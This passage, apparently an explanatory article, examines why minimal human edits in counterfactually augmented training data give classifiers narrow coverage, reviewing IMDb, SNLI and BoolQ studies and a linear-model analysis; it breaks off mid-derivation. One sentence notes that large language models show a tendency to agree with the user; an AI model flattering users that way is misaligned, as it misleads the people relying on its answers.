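# How narrow human edits limit counterfactually augmented training text

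## What minimal edits are and what they are meant to teach a model

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is text for training classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as "positive" and "negative". To make it, a person takes an example with a known category, or label, and changes as little as possible until a different label is correct. Both versions go into the training set. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* to make language models rely less on patterns that predict the right answer in one collection of texts but fail in another. Later results were mixed. One explanation is that human edits are too narrow, because an editor changes only one or two of the several properties that usually bear on a text's label, and a model trained on the result may learn only those.

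A minimal edit changes a text only as much as needed to flip its correct label. The text before the edit is the original example (called the "seed" in many papers), and the text after it is the revised example.

Most of the experiments used BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, and its 2019 relative RoBERTa. Such models are first trained on a large body of unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes fine-tuning as a second stage that starts from the resulting parameters and adjusts all of them on labelled examples of a single task. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the comparison between kinds of training data still matters, but the scores themselves no longer do.

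### Shortcuts

A classifier learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, whether or not a human reader would accept it as a reason. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a simple word-weighting model on IMDb film reviews, "horror" was one of the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" was a sign of a positive one. Words such as "script", "minutes", "will" and "my" also carried large weights. Naming a film's genre doesn't express an opinion of it, but "horror" appeared more often in that sample's negative reviews than in its positive ones, so a model scores higher if it treats the word as a negative sign.

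A classifier trained on film reviews can use genre to help predict sentiment as long as the test reviews come from the same source. As Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, most consumer products do not belong to film genres, but "excellent" and "awful" keep their meaning. When a model that relied on genre is run on reviews of toasters, it loses part of what it relied on, and it has learned less than it could have about the words that carry over.

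The general name for this is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its best-known example, an image network recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach, because it has learned to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Researchers split an ordinary test set off at random from the same pool as the training data, so its cows stand on grass too and it cannot expose this rule. Exposing the rule takes an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source.

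Here, a shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Papers often call it a "spurious" feature. A label-relevant feature, usually called "causal" or "robust", is a property whose link to the label holds in every setting.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition of a shortcut. It argues that no single word has a legitimate link to a label in a language-understanding task. Even "amazing" has no such link to a positive review, since a competent reader knows that the word also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences. By that standard, a classifier that counts "awful" as negative is taking a shortcut too. The looser definition is more useful to someone who wants a film-review classifier to work on toaster reviews, because "awful" is negative there as well. But the objection still matters, because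 meaning depends on how words combine, and the word an editor changes is only a rough stand-in for the feature behind it.

Newer models have their own shortcuts. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) lists shortcuts in large language models, including a preference for option A in multiple-choice questions and a tendency to agree with the user.

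### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues hired editors on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For the film reviews, they dropped the longest fifth of the reviews in the IMDb training set to keep the job manageable, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. They gave each review to two workers, who were told to revise it so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

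The researchers read every submission and rejected about 2% of them, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Where both versions of a review passed, they kept one at random. That left 1,707 original reviews for training, each with a single revision, plus 245 for validation and 488 for testing. (How far two editors of the same review agreed, and what kinds of change they made, is a matter for the next section.)

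Their other task was natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. The original pairs came from SNLI, a corpus of 570,152 sentence pairs. To create it, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three new captions, one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*).

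Each original pair of premise and hypothesis received four revisions, because editors could change either sentence to fit either of the two other labels. One group of tasks asked workers to keep the premise and rewrite the hypothesis once for each new label, and another group asked for the reverse. For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows in surprise, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. One editor changed the label to entailment by writing "The man wears glasses", and an editor changed it to neutral by writing "The man wears bifocals".

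Three other workers checked the label of every pair, and the researchers kept an original only if all four of its revisions were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set had 1,666 originals and 6,664 revised pairs, about 8,300 in all. Workers earned $0.65 per revision and, in the pilot studies, spent about five minutes on a review and four on a sentence.

### Why an untouched word should stop counting

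The method works by balancing how often irrelevant words appear with each label. Suppose that 100 training reviews contain the word "horror", 70 of them negative and 30 positive. A model that sees only this word does well to guess "negative". Editors then reverse the verdict of every review but leave "horror" in place, because the genre has nothing to do with the verdict. This adds 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing "horror", which brings the total to 100 of each, so the word no longer helps predict the label. "Awful" still goes with negative reviews, because editors remove it when they make a review positive.

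A word that the edits leave in place ends up equally common under both labels, whatever the starting ratio was. Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to know in advance that words like "horror" or "script" are a problem. Editors only need to know what makes a review positive. Language models now do some of the editing, on the same reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) has a model rewrite the premise so that a suspicious phrase appears with two conflicting labels.

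Kaushik and colleagues found that adding revised reviews to the training data works roughly as planned. Their word-weighting model, trained on original reviews alone, classified 80.0% of original test reviews correctly but only 51.0% of revised ones, which is about chance. After training on both, it classified 83.7% of the originals and 87.3% of the revisions correctly, and the genre words were no longer among its strong predictors.

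The inference data allow a sharper check. SNLI's crowd workers wrote their false captions in predictable ways, so a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis without seeing the premise. In the edited set, each original hypothesis appears with three different premises and a different label each time, so a model that sees only the hypothesis can label at most one of the three correctly. A hypothesis-only network reached 60.2% accuracy on the original test pairs after training on 8,300 unedited examples, but 44.0% after training on 8,300 original and revised ones. Always choosing the most common label would have given 34.7%, so training on the edited set removed well over half of the network's advantage over that baseline.

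The result that drew attention was that training on edited reviews improved accuracy on new kinds of text. BERT, fine-tuned on about 3,400 film reviews of which half were revisions, classified 85.1% of Amazon product reviews correctly. An unaugmented baseline, trained on the same number of reviews but only originals, scored 80.0%. On Twitter messages and Yelp reviews, BERT gained about four points. The researchers tried five types of model on the three test sets, and the edited data gave better results in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. The exception was a model built on ELMo, an older system for representing words, which did slightly worse on Amazon reviews (78.4% against 79.1%). The edited data helped even though half of its reviews repeated most of the wording of the other half, so it contained only half as many original reviews as the baseline's data. On ordinary IMDb reviews, the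 kind of text it was trained on, BERT did slightly worse with the edits (88.5%) than without them (90.2%).

Counterfactual augmentation did not bring the same improvement in natural language inference. Models trained on SNLI are usually tested out of distribution on MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English, including telephone calls and government reports. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that RoBERTa did no better on MNLI when trained on the 8,300 original and revised pairs than when trained on 8,300 ordinary ones.

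### Two children eating pizza

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation, illustrated by one example, for why training on minimal edits helps with reviews but not with inference. The premise is that a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. It entails the hypothesis that the two children near the lady are eating something. To produce a contradiction, an annotator can change "eating" to "drinking", or keep the verb and change "two" to "three".

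Either changing "eating" to "drinking" or changing the number would be enough to flip the label. The instructions forbid unnecessary edits, so a worker should make only one of these changes. A worker who follows the instructions therefore leaves other label-relevant features alone, and one paid $0.65 per revision has no reason to look for a less obvious edit.

The argument about "horror" also applies to this pair. The word "two" appears in both versions of the hypothesis and agrees with the premise in both, but one version is labeled entailment and the other contradiction. Agreement in number therefore looks uninformative, just as genre did. Joshi and He note that a simple word-counting classifier trained on these two examples would put all its weight on the verbs. It would then misclassify "The three children near the lady are eating something", where only the number conflicts with the premise.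 A model trained on unedited examples might have learned to check the number. The balancing that removes a shortcut also removes useful evidence, because the data don't distinguish an irrelevant word from a relevant one that the editor didn't need to change.

One pair proves little, because other annotators may have changed numbers in other pairs and so given the model evidence about numbers. The important measure is coverage, the share of label-relevant features that the edits in a dataset change. Nobody can list every label-relevant feature in English, so researchers usually work with edit types, which most papers call "perturbation types". These are classes of edit defined by their form, such as negation, a changed number word, an insertion or the replacement of one word by another.

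The other dataset on which Joshi and He tested the idea consists of yes/no questions. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) collected 16,000 such questions from real Google searches and paired each with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. For *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020), workers rewrote about 4,000 of them so that the answer flipped. Workers could add or remove at most four terms, and they had to keep writing variants of each question until one left a RoBERTa model with low confidence in the right answer. The result was about 17,000 questions. The four-term limit explicitly encourages small edits, while the requirement to produce a hard question encourages more inventive ones.

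A model trained on CAD may fail in two distinct ways. It may ignore label-relevant features that nobody edited, as with the number of children, or it may keep relying on shortcuts that nobody broke. Editing protects against a shortcut only if the editors leave it in place while they change the label, and only in the examples they edit.

Both conditions can fail. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that the odds that an MNLI pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They also confirmed that BERT models trained on that data exploit negation words. An annotator who adds "not" to create a contradiction introduces the word together with the new label, which adds one more case to a pattern of this kind.

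Unedited examples may weaken the effect of edited ones. In the sentiment experiments of Kaushik and colleagues, Naive Bayes, a basic word-counting classifier, got 91.2% of revised reviews right when it trained on the 1,707 originals and their revisions, but only 48.4% when it trained on the same revisions and 19,000 originals. The thousands of reviews without a revised partner probably reinforced the old associations and outweighed the edited reviews. BERT's accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.9%, so a stronger model may suffer much less from this.

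The two possible problems need different tests. Neglect shows up on examples whose label depends on a feature the editors never changed, and a surviving shortcut shows up on examples where it predicts the wrong label. They may also need different remedies. More varied edits should reduce neglect, but variety alone does not stop annotators from writing "not" whenever they need a contradiction.

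## What annotators changed, and what they left

The edited texts offer evidence about coverage before anyone trains a model on them. Two workers revised every film review, so Kaushik and colleagues could see how much two people's edits differ under the same instructions.

### Two editors of one review

For each editor, the researchers marked every position in the original review where that person replaced or inserted something. They then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of positions both editors changed divided by the number at least one of them changed. Over all reviews, the similarity was 25.5%. Two editors who each change ten positions and have four in common score 4 out of 16, or 25%, so about four in ten of the positions a typical editor changed were also changed by the other.

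Agreement fell as reviews got longer. It was 41.6% for reviews of at most 50 tokens (words and punctuation marks), 26.3% for those of 101 to 150, and 16.2% for the longest, which had just over 300. A very short review may contain only one verdict, which both editors have to reverse, but a long one contains many, and the editors apparently differed on which ones to change.

This low agreement means that any one revision leaves alone many places that another worker thought needed changing, so it covers only part of what makes the review positive or negative. It also means that the revisions taken together touch more than any one person's would. Keeping only one of the two revisions discarded the second opinion on each review but preserved the variation from one review to the next. The final datasets for the two tasks contain the work of 518 people.

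Patchy editing weakens a word's link with the label without removing it. Suppose "dull" appears in 100 negative reviews and no positive ones, and editors rewriting those reviews as positive remove the word from 60 and leave it in 40. The combined data then contain "dull" in 100 negative reviews and 40 positive ones, so 71% of the reviews with the word are negative, when the figure should be nearly 100%. It would be 50% if no editor had removed the word, so a model would underrate "dull" but not ignore it.

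Jaccard similarity measures only where people edited, not how. If two workers each swap one adjective for another in different sentences, they count as disagreeing, although a model would learn much the same thing from both edits. The edits may therefore be repetitive even though their positions are scattered.

### The kinds of change

Kaushik and colleagues read through the revised reviews and found eight common patterns. Annotators replaced modifiers ("fascinating" became "expected") or inserted them, for example by adding "predictable" to a description of Atlantis's landscape. They also inserted whole phrases and changed ratings, in one case from 3 stars to 8. They toned down praise with qualifiers, so that "more and more intriguing" became "only slightly more intriguing", and gave the same fact a different slant, changing "not all of the story makes full sense" to "some of the story makes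 sense". They recast facts as hopes (a fantastic world became one "supposed to be fantastic") and suggested sarcasm by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

The eight patterns are more varied than the pizza example suggests. Annotators sometimes used sarcasm or disappointed hope to reverse a verdict while keeping the word of praise. The researchers gave no counts for the patterns, so the subtle ones may be rare.

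The most frequent changes in their lists involve ordinary words. When workers made a negative review positive, the words they most often removed included "bad", "worst", "waste", "nothing" and "never", and those they most often inserted included "great", "good", "best", "amazing" and "better". When they made a positive review negative, they often removed "great", "good" and "love", but "bad" is the only plainly negative word among the ten they inserted most. Perhaps people use more varied words to criticise a film than to praise it. Seven words appear in both the removed and inserted top-ten lists for this direction ("movie", "film", "like", "really", "would", "see" and "story"), which suggests that workers often rewrote the whole phrase around a judgement.

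The same paper names "even" among the seemingly irrelevant words that editors never touch, but "even" is also in the lists of words they removed and inserted most often. Editors probably changed it as part of phrases such as "not even", where it helps express the verdict. Edited and unedited vocabulary are therefore less distinct than the argument about "horror" suggests.

A minimal edit can leave praise in a review that is now labeled negative. In one example, the original reviewer concedes that a film has hardly any action but finds the ending "still shocking". To make the review negative, the editor added a parenthetical remark about having no reason to watch past ten minutes, but left the compliment to the ending in place.

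For the inference task, the researchers listed seven patterns for edited hypotheses and seven for edited premises. Workers substituted people and objects, changed or removed actions, added details or relationships, altered numbers, used negation, or replaced a specific word with a more abstract one ("woman" with "person"). The most frequently edited words are typical of photo captions, such as "man", "woman", "black", "blue", "sitting", "standing" and "wearing". "No" is among the most inserted words only where workers rewrote a hypothesis into a contradiction, and this skew matters for the shortcuts discussed later.

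### Counting edits by their form

Joshi and He counted edits automatically, using rules that sort each change by its grammatical form. The rules come from Polyjuice, a system for generating edited sentences that Wu and colleagues published in 2021.

| Edit type | What the editor does | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the rest of the sentence structure | 2,760 (40.0%) | 1,866 (35.3%) |
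| Lexical | Replaces a few words with others of the same part of speech | 1,568 (22.7%) | 1,737 (32.9%) |
| Insert | Only adds words or short phrases | 1,462 (21.2%) | 536 (10.2%) |
| Delete | Only removes words or short phrases | 562 (8.1%) | 44 (0.8%) |
| Quantifier | Changes a number word | 344 (5.0%) | 414 (7.8%) |
| Negation | Changes a negating word such as "not" | 200 (2.9%) | 683 (12.9%) |

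Three types make up 84% of the SNLI examples. The counts include both the original and the revised member of each pair, so the 344 quantifier examples represent about 172 edits. Annotators did change numbers, so the full training set contains some evidence that numbers matter, but it contains eight times as many phrase replacements as quantifier edits.

Negation made up more than four times as large a share of the edits to BoolQ questions, and workers hardly ever just deleted something. Deletions may have been rare because search questions contain few words that can be removed. These workers were also limited to changing four terms and were asked to fool a model, so the comparison cannot show whether the task or the instructions caused the difference.

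Edit types defined by form are a poor measure of which label-relevant features changed. Changing "swimming" to "running" is a lexical edit, and so is changing "woman" to "man" or "red" to "blue". An annotator who changed only actions could therefore make as many lexical edits as one who also changed colours, sexes and places.

An edit's category can also obscure the feature it changes. One hypothesis in the data of Kaushik and colleagues reads "A tall person on a bike". To make the premise entail it, an editor added that the woman was riding in a competition "for people above 7 ft". The researchers classed this edit as a numerical modification, and under the table's definitions it would be an insertion, but the feature it changes is the rider's height.

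The largest type, resemantic, is also the vaguest. Joshi and He describe it as a broad category that covers others, such as lexical. The rules also miss many edits. The SNLI counts come to 3,448 edits when halved, but the training set contains 6,664 revised pairs, so nearly half of the revisions are missing from the table. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, ran a detector from the same system on edits written by language models, and it left between 37% and 65% of them unclassified, depending on the model and the task. The counts are good evidence that some forms are scarce, but they are weak evidence of how many distinct features the common forms reach.

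### Repeated wording

Huang and colleagues used a cruder measure that doesn't rely on categories. They counted distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, in the 8,300 original and revised SNLI pairs and in 8,300 ordinary ones. The edited set had 4,800 distinct single words and the ordinary set had 6,200. For 4-grams, the figures were 42,500 and 60,200. At each length from two to four words, the edited set had about 70% as many distinct n-grams as the ordinary set.

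The 1,666 originals contained 21,500 distinct 4-grams. Adding 6,664 revisions roughly doubled that number, or about three new 4-grams per revised pair. Adding the same number of unedited examples instead would have produced nearly twice as many new 4-grams.

Some of this loss follows from the design. Each original appears with four revisions that each keep one of its sentences, and Huang and colleagues note that a rule of minimal editing should reduce the variety per example. A set of edits could repeat most of its wording and still change every label-relevant feature somewhere. But a model trained on the edited set gets less varied language for the same number of labels.

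The film reviews are even closer to their originals. Dixit and colleagues measured the edit distance between each review and its human revision. This is the amount of inserting, deleting and replacing needed to turn one into the other, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average was 0.156, so workers changed roughly a sixth of the text. In a separate trial, people who edited MNLI sentences without any aid averaged 0.484, probably because hypotheses are so short that one changed phrase is a large part of the text. The paper's diversity score for the reviews also compares each revision with its own original, so it is another measure of closeness and cannot show whether the editors' changes resembled one another.

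### What the unedited words still predict

If editors changed everything that bears on sentiment, and no shortcuts existed, the rest of a review would not predict its label. Kaushik and colleagues checked this by deleting the edited spans from the original training reviews, training models on the remaining text with the same labels, and testing them on intact reviews. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their support vector machine (SVM), which weights individual words, reached 57.8%, Naive Bayes 59.1%, and a small recurrent network 60.2%. The model built on ELMo scored 50.3% and BERT 49.2%.

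With 488 test reviews, a guessing classifier's score typically varies by about two points in either direction by chance. The three simple models therefore detected a real but weak signal in the leftover text, and the other two detected none. BERT's failure is weak evidence that there was no signal, because deletion leaves broken sentences, and a model that uses words in context may learn little from those that applies to whole sentences.

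In a later paper on why edited data help, Kaushik and colleagues replaced words instead of deleting them. In the 1,707 original reviews, they replaced a growing share of the edited words with random vocabulary words and trained classifiers on the result. Then they did the same with the unedited words. They repeated each replacement five times and tested the classifiers on intact text, including Yelp reviews with equal numbers of each label, so chance accuracy on those reviews is 50%.

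| Training reviews | Original IMDb | Revised IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, intact | 87.8 | 51.8 | 79.9 |
| SVM, edited words random | 76.7 | 17.1 | 51.5 |
| SVM, unedited words random | 78.0 | 74.3 | 81.4 |
| BERT, intact | 87.4 | 82.2 | 83.7 |
| BERT, edited words random | 69.0 | 31.8 | 52.3 |
| BERT, unedited words random | 71.3 | 81.0 | 70.1 |

With every edited word scrambled, the SVM still classified 76.7% of the original film reviews correctly. It scored 17.1% on the revised reviews, far below chance. A revised review keeps the unedited words of its original but has the opposite label, so the model gave 83% of the revisions the original's label. In film reviews, at least, the words that editors left alone carry a great deal of information about how the reviewer felt.

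That is hard to reconcile with the 57.8% from the deletion test. Deleting a word or replacing it at random should have nearly the same effect on an SVM that only weighs words. Part of the gap may come from different baselines, since the SVM trained on intact reviews scores 87.8% in this experiment and 80.0% in the earlier one. Comparisons within each experiment are therefore safer than comparisons between them. BERT's 69.0% at least confirms that its chance-level score after deletion was not due to a lack of useful information in the remaining text.

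The Yelp results show that the human editors had found the words that carry over to other kinds of text. Without those words, both models fell to about chance on Yelp's restaurant and shop reviews. Without any of the other words, the SVM did slightly better on Yelp than it had with intact text, and with half of the other words scrambled, it reached 84.1%. When the researchers instead scrambled the words to which a neural network gave the most attention, the SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell only to 75.9%, so this automatic method had mostly missed the words that carry over.

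BERT lost 13.6 points on Yelp when the researchers randomized all the unedited words. It may have been using label-relevant material that the editors left unchanged. But unedited words make up five-sixths of a review, and text with that much noise is hard for any model to learn from. When the researchers randomized only a fifth of the unedited words, roughly as many as the editors had changed, BERT reached 85.3%, slightly above its original score.

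The leftovers predict the label for films and fail on Yelp, but the experiments do not establish that they are all shortcuts. "The plot falls apart" is a reason to call a film review negative, but it doesn't help with restaurant reviews because nobody writes it in one. The leftovers may also mix general words of praise and blame with film-specific shortcuts that mislead on Yelp, so that the two cancel out. Neither the deletion test nor the random-word test separates leftover shortcuts from leftover label-relevant features. Still, if editors had missed a large amount of general praise and blame, the SVM should have scored higher than 51.5% on Yelp.

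The result also depends on how people mark the text. Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment on older film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the passages that justified the label but had not rewritten them. The SVM's accuracy on Yelp fell by 16.9 points when the highlighted words were randomized and by 14.6 points when the other words were, so the unhighlighted words mattered almost as much.

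For inference, where narrow edits seem to do the most harm, the evidence is thinner. The random-word experiment used words that annotators had highlighted as explaining the label, not words that editors had changed. The researchers also kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, which removed every neutral pair and left only entailment and contradiction. On MNLI pairs from genres that also appear in its training set, BERT's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 53.3% when the highlighted words were random and to 70.8% when the other words were random. But many of these pairs had far more highlighted words than other words. In a second sample with similar numbers of each, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 54.6% and 61.9%, respectively, so the other words looked much more important than in the first sample.

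Highlighting ten words also marks far more of the text than a minimal edit would change. A person who explains why a lady's two children are "eating something" might highlight the children, the number, the pizza and the verb. An editor who wants a contradiction changes only the verb. The inference experiment shows that people can identify the words that matter when they may mark as many as they like, but not how many of those words one-word edits would change.

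### Why the edits are narrow

The most obvious cause of these narrow edits is the instruction to avoid unnecessary changes. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), guidelines for this kind of work call for minimal edits but also for creativity and variety, including changes to adjectives, entities and events. Kaushik and colleagues did not mention variety in their instructions.

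An instruction to change little explains why each edit is small, but not why the same few edits recur across a dataset. A worker could follow it and still change a number in one pair, a colour in the next and a place in the one after. Researchers have suggested several explanations for the repetition.

Pay is one possible explanation for the narrow edits. Workers received a fixed fee per revision, which came to around $7.80 an hour for film reviews and $9.75 for sentence pairs at the speeds of the pilot studies. Paying by the item rewards workers who find a quick kind of edit and repeat it. But at four or five minutes a revision, the workers do not seem to have rushed. Huang and colleagues report that researchers who wrote similar edits for their own test sets mostly needed one to three minutes per example. We don't know whether better pay would have led to more varied edits.

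Joshi and He suspect that workers fall back on simple patterns, and research on annotators' habits offers some support. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) had 73 Mechanical Turk workers write 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages, and recorded their keystrokes and working time. They looked for signs of satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer rather than seeking the best one. They also measured how similar each worker's questions were to one another and how much wording the worker copied from the passage. Workers who took such shortcuts tended to do worse on the cognitive reflection test, which consists of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong.

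A model trained on questions from the workers who copied most scored 83.8% on other workers' questions, against 86.9% for a model trained on a random set of workers. Malaviya and colleagues found no such loss for workers who repeated the same construction (86.9% against 86.6%), which is the habit closest to making the same edit over and over. Workers did not use shortcuts more as they completed more questions, so fatigue does not look like the cause, although no one was supposed to write more than 32. These workers were writing questions, and the same habits may show up differently in people who edit sentences, because they have less freedom.

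The other common explanation is priming, in which people who have just read a text tend to write something close to it. An editor has the original on the screen and sees its most conspicuous word first. Gardner and colleagues advise anyone who has annotators write text to look for ways to reduce the effect. Dixit and colleagues suggest that priming may explain why, on text from other sources, human revisions of film reviews helped their classifier less than machine-written ones did, but they did not test this directly.

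The agreement figures are some evidence against priming, at least for reviews. If the original text dictated the edit, two people who revised the same review should have changed the same places, but on long reviews they mostly did not. They agreed far more on the shortest reviews, and SNLI sentences are shorter still, so priming could be stronger in the inference data. Records of who made which edit would help distinguish priming from habit. Many workers making the same change in one text would suggest priming, while one worker making the same change in many different texts would suggest habit. Malaviya and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish annotations worker by worker, which would allow this comparison.

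## What a linear model predicts when only some features are edited

Joshi and He worked out how a very simple classifier treats the features that annotators left alone, which can't be learned from counting edits. The classifier multiplies each feature of a text by a weight and adds up the results. The calculation is short enough to check by hand, and one of its published results contains an error that makes narrow edits look worse than they are.

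### The model

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each example is a list of numerical features, some label-relevant and the rest shortcuts. Each feature equals y times a fixed mean, plus random noise from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). A feature with a mean of 0.5 therefore averages 0.5 in positive examples and −0.5 in negative ones. The noise is independent across features. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two kinds of feature. They differ only in new settings, where label-relevant features keep their means and shortcuts may not.

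The classifier learns by least squares, which means that it picks the weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to y, measured by the average squared difference. These weights depend only on the average product of each feature with the label and the average product of each pair of features. If the noise has a variance of 1, the solution for unedited data is:

weight of a feature = its mean ÷ (1 + the sum of all squared means)

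A shortcut thus gets the same weight as a label-relevant feature with the same mean.

In this model, an edit changes the label from y to −y and shifts each edited feature by −2y times its mean. Take a positive example in which a feature with a mean of 0.5 has the value 0.8, which is the mean plus 0.3 of noise. The edit changes the value to −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which is typical of a negative example but keeps the original's noise.

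Suppose first that editors shift every label-relevant feature and no shortcuts, and that every original has one revision. The average product of a shortcut and the label is the shortcut's mean among the originals and minus that mean among the revisions, because the label has reversed and the shortcut has not moved. These averages cancel, as the counts of "horror" did. The shortcut's average product with each edited feature cancels in the same way, so the shortcut cannot get a weight indirectly through those features. Its weight is exactly zero, and the classifier uses only the label-relevant features.

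Suppose editors change only some of the label-relevant features. The shortcut got zero weight because nobody had edited it. For the same reason, a label-relevant feature that nobody edits gets zero weight, however reliable it is. This happened in the pizza example, where the number of children appeared uninformative because the annotator had changed the verb instead.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) argues that, in language data generally, a word can correlate with a label that would stay the same if someone changed the word, and a feature can show no correlation with a label that depends on it. Incomplete edits create the second situation artificially, so checking correlations in the edited data would miss important features that editors had skipped.

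Real annotators usually change a feature in at least some revisions. If they change it in a share q of the revisions, its average product with the label falls to q times the original value, because the revisions that change it preserve its link with the label and the others reverse that link. Number words account for 5.0% of the inference edits that Joshi and He could classify. If numbers mattered equally in every pair, their link with the label would fall to a twentieth of its original strength.

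### Why shortcuts get weight at all

An earlier toy model, which Kaushik and colleagues analysed in their paper on why edited data help, gives a different reason why a classifier might use shortcuts. A hidden common cause influences two features, but only one affects the label. If that causal feature is measured perfectly, least squares gives the other feature no weight. If it is measured with noise, the other feature provides extra information about its true value, so some of the weight moves there.

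When there is no measurement noise and every other variance and coefficient in their formula is set to 1, the causal feature has a weight of 1 and the shortcut has a weight of 0. Noise with a variance of 1 changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.2. As the noise grows without limit, the weights approach 0 and 0.5. Kaushik and colleagues argue that text has a similar problem, because a network trained on a limited sample represents the meaning of a review imperfectly even though all the words are visible.

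Kaushik and colleagues also consider the case where a reviewer's opinion causes the words, rather than the reverse. The classifier then uses both features even without measurement noise, because each is an imperfect sign of the opinion. Joshi and He's model also assumes that the opinion causes the words. But the Kaushik model has only one causal feature, so every edit in it is complete, and it cannot show what happens when editors miss a feature. Kaushik and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative and use it mainly to motivate the experiments with random words.

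### A worked example

The size of the damage depends on how much evidence the unedited features carried. Suppose all noise has variance 1, and the squared means sum to 1 over the label-relevant features and to 1 over the shortcuts. Let m be the edited features' share of the label-relevant sum, which measures coverage with stronger features counting for more.

The classifier labels an example positive when its weighted sum of features, or score, is above zero. Its accuracy is Φ(z), where z is the average score in positive examples divided by the score's standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve to the left of a point z standard deviations above the centre. Without edits, each feature's weight is proportional to its mean. When the weights are rescaled to equal the means, the label-relevant features and the shortcuts each add 1 to the average score. The variance is 2, so z is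 2/√2, or 1.41, and the accuracy is 92.1%.

When the shortcuts carry no information, the average score falls to 1 while the variance stays at 2, and accuracy drops to 76.0%. If the shortcuts reverse, they cancel the label-relevant features, and accuracy falls to chance. After complete edits, the average and the variance are both 1 in every setting, so accuracy is Φ(1), or 84.1%. After incomplete edits, they are both m, so accuracy is Φ(√m).

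| Training data | Shortcuts as in training | Shortcuts uninformative | Shortcuts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Complete edits | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Incomplete edits, m = 0.75 | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Incomplete edits, m = 0.5 | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Incomplete edits, m = 0.25 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |

In the linear model, edits always lower accuracy on data like the original training set, because they remove evidence that is predictive there. BERT's small drop in accuracy on ordinary IMDb reviews fits this prediction. The reversed shortcuts in the last column occur in a test set of fully revised examples, where the label-relevant features match the new label but the shortcuts still match the old one. This fits a result from Kaushik and colleagues, whose word-weighting model, trained only on original reviews, scored near chance on revised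 ones.

Whether edits help depends on how the shortcuts behave in the test data. If the shortcuts keep a fraction k of their original strength, incomplete edits beat no edits only when m is greater than (1 + k)²/2. This threshold is 0.5 when k is 0, and it falls to 0.125 when the shortcuts reverse direction at half strength (k = −0.5). Once k exceeds about 0.41, the threshold is above 1, so even complete edits do worse than none. This might happen in an example from Kaushik and colleagues, where the link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may hold for audiobooks but fail for kitchen appliances. A result on a single out-of-distribution test therefore depends as much on the test set as on the edits.

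### An error in Proposition 1

In Proposition 1, Joshi and He compare incomplete edits with no edits, under the same assumptions as in the worked example. They use test data in which the shortcuts are uninformative, and measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the score of the ideal classifier that complete edits produce. They conclude that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when m is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77, but the correct threshold is 0.5.

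To check this, multiply each feature's value by its mean and add up the products within each group. Call the sum E for the edited label-relevant features, U for the unedited ones and S for the shortcuts. The three classifiers then give these scores:

- ideal: (E + U)/2
- no edits: (E + U + S)/3
- incomplete edits: E/(1 + m)

If the squared means in a group add up to t, the group's sum averages t in positive examples and −t in negative ones, with a variance of t within each class. Its average square is therefore t + t². The average of (E + U)² is then 2, and the average of E² is m + m². In the test data, S has mean 0 and variance 1, so its average square is 1.

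Without edits, the difference from the ideal score is (E + U)/6 − S/3. The average square of this difference is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6, so edits help only if they reduce it below 1/6.

With incomplete edits, the difference is (E + U)/2 − E/(1 + m). Squaring it and taking averages gives:

error = 1/2 + m/(1 + m) − [average of (E + U)E]/(1 + m)

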